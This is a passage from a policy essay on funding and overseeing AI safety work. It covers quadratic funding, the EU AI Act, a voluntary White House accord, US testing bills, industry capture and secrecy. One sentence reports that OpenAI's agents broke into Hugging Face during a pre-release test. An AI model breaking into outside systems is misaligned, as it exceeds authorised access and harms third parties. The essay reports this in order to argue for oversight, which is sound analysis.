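Contributions of 1, 4 and 9 have square roots of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the project gets 6 squared, or 36. The contributors gave 14 of that and the government adds the other 22. If a single developer had given all 14, the project would have received 14 and no public money. The formula therefore favours projects that several developers find useful over those that mainly benefit one.

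The formula uses square roots because they cancel out free riding. If contributor i gives one more dollar, the project's total rises by √F/√cᵢ dollars. In the example, another dollar from the contributor who gave $1 adds $6 to the project, one from the contributor who gave $4 adds $3, and one from the contributor who gave $9 adds $2. Each contributor stops giving when another dollar would bring them only a dollar's worth of benefit. At that point, an extra dollar for the project is worth 1/6 of a dollar to the first contributor, 1/3 to the second and 1/2 to the third. These add up to one dollar, so the contributors as a group would gain nothing from a larger or smaller project.

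Each of the five developers could give 10 to the project that costs 250, and the government would add 200. If one of them gave nothing, the total would fall to 160 and the project would fail. That developer would save 10 but lose the 40 the research is worth to it, so it has a good reason to contribute.

The calculation counts only benefits to contributors. Trout responds that the fees make developers care about outsiders' safety too, because research that lowers the risk lowers the fee. This incentive works for research that reduces a risk everyone already accepts, but works badly for research that might reveal a new danger, such as experiments with deliberately deceptive models. The results could persuade the surveyed experts that the risk is higher, which would raise the fees of the developers that paid for the study. A government using this method would still need to fund such research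 through ordinary grants.

Fraud is the other weakness. A developer that gives 16 gets no top-up, but if it pretends to be four separate contributors giving 4 each, the project receives 64, of which 48 is public money. Gitcoin, an organisation that uses quadratic funding to support free software, has had to work hard to detect fake accounts. With only a handful of large AI companies contributing, fake accounts would be much easier to spot, but the companies could more easily make secret deals to support one another's projects. Trout would ban such deals and calls for more testing of both the funding method and the survey.

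### Rules and audits

Insurance and fees can make caution cheaper, but a developer that is rich or reckless enough may pay and carry on. Rules can set a minimum for every developer, though their record in computer security is mixed. Moore called security by compliance "at best a qualified failure", since companies can comply with many rules by having the right procedures, whether or not those procedures work. Certification has also failed, as when researchers used paper clips to defeat card payment terminals officially certified as tamper-proof.

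#### The European Union

The EU has the broadest powers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to any such developer that wants European customers, including Meta, which refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply.

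#### The White House accord

The American approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) agreed to a one-page accord. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but there is still no penalty for missing them. The Associated Press reported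 in November that the government had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and so has a commercial interest in it. The larger problem is that the accord covers only the companies that signed it. If the most careless developer did not sign, the accord does little to reduce a weakest-link risk.

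In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators should learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who could lose access for writing a critical report will find it harder to write one. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a model, don't have this problem because a bank can't dismiss them.

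#### Bills in the United States

Several members of Congress want to make such checks compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and could take another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through.

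A review before release would also come too late for some accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of models that nobody outside the company could use yet. A new version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to addressing this problem. It would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the bill's chances, but its Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the start of December.

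The same version would override state laws only if they are less strict. That matters for measures such as Illinois' SB 315, which deals with audits of frontier developers. A state could keep requiring stricter audits than Congress does. Because the large developers sell in every state, one state's rule could affect what they do everywhere.

### Objections to public provision

#### Capture by the industry

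Public bodies often depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government, and Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide another £100 million in credits for using their models. The companies' support is nominally worth twice the government's. The lab won't be judging its donors, because it will work on vaccines and detecting biological threats, but an institute that tests models would be in a much more awkward position if it relied on such gifts.

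Companies could be required to pay without choosing who gets the money. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The signatories of the White House accord could adopt the same arrangement. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder in AI, because many of the people who understand AI models work for the companies that build them.

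#### Poor selection of projects

Officials may also fund the wrong research. They often lack the expertise to judge it, and a conventional proposal is easier to defend if it fails. For problems with a reliable test, a government can avoid much of this by offering a prize for the best result, since it then doesn't have to guess who will succeed. It can also use quadratic funding to let developers show what they need. Neither method works well for speculative research on future systems, where nobody knows what would count as success. For that research, the best a funder can do is probably to support several competing approaches, use more than one group of reviewers, and require grant holders to publish their failures.

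#### National security and openness

A government may want both to publish what it learns about AI and to keep it secret. The Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government has good reason to hide a prompt that produces weapon instructions, but developers and the public have equally good reason to know what the tests cover.

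In 2006, NIST published a method, written with the NSA's help, for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Researchers soon noticed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. In 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done so, NIST told people to stop using the method. This damaged trust in NIST, despite its excellent work on the Advanced Encryption Standard.

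Giving the two jobs to separate organisations would help. The NSA could run secret tests, as Gottheimer's bill proposes, while CAISSI published its methods and general findings under a law that let it withhold only dangerous details. Gottheimer points out that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace the government, so some secret testing seems unavoidable.

Secrecy between allies is harder to deal with. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Britain later said its institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements. The EU has more leverage because its market is larger. It can make testing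 a condition of selling there, but this doesn't give it access to models that developers keep for their own use.

#### Rules that entrench large companies

Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that form a "moat" around their business, Baker Botts reports. The worry is reasonable because compliance costs don't shrink with company size. A $5 million audit equals 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million.

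Most proposals therefore apply only to the largest developers or models. The EU, for instance, presumes that a model is subject to stricter duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Public money can further reduce the burden on small companies by providing free testing tools and evaluations, so they don't have to develop their own. But smaller companies can't stay exempt indefinitely, because as training becomes cheaper, a developer below the threshold will eventually be able to build what only the largest can build today. Regulators will then have to judge models by what they can do as well as by how much computing power was used to train them.
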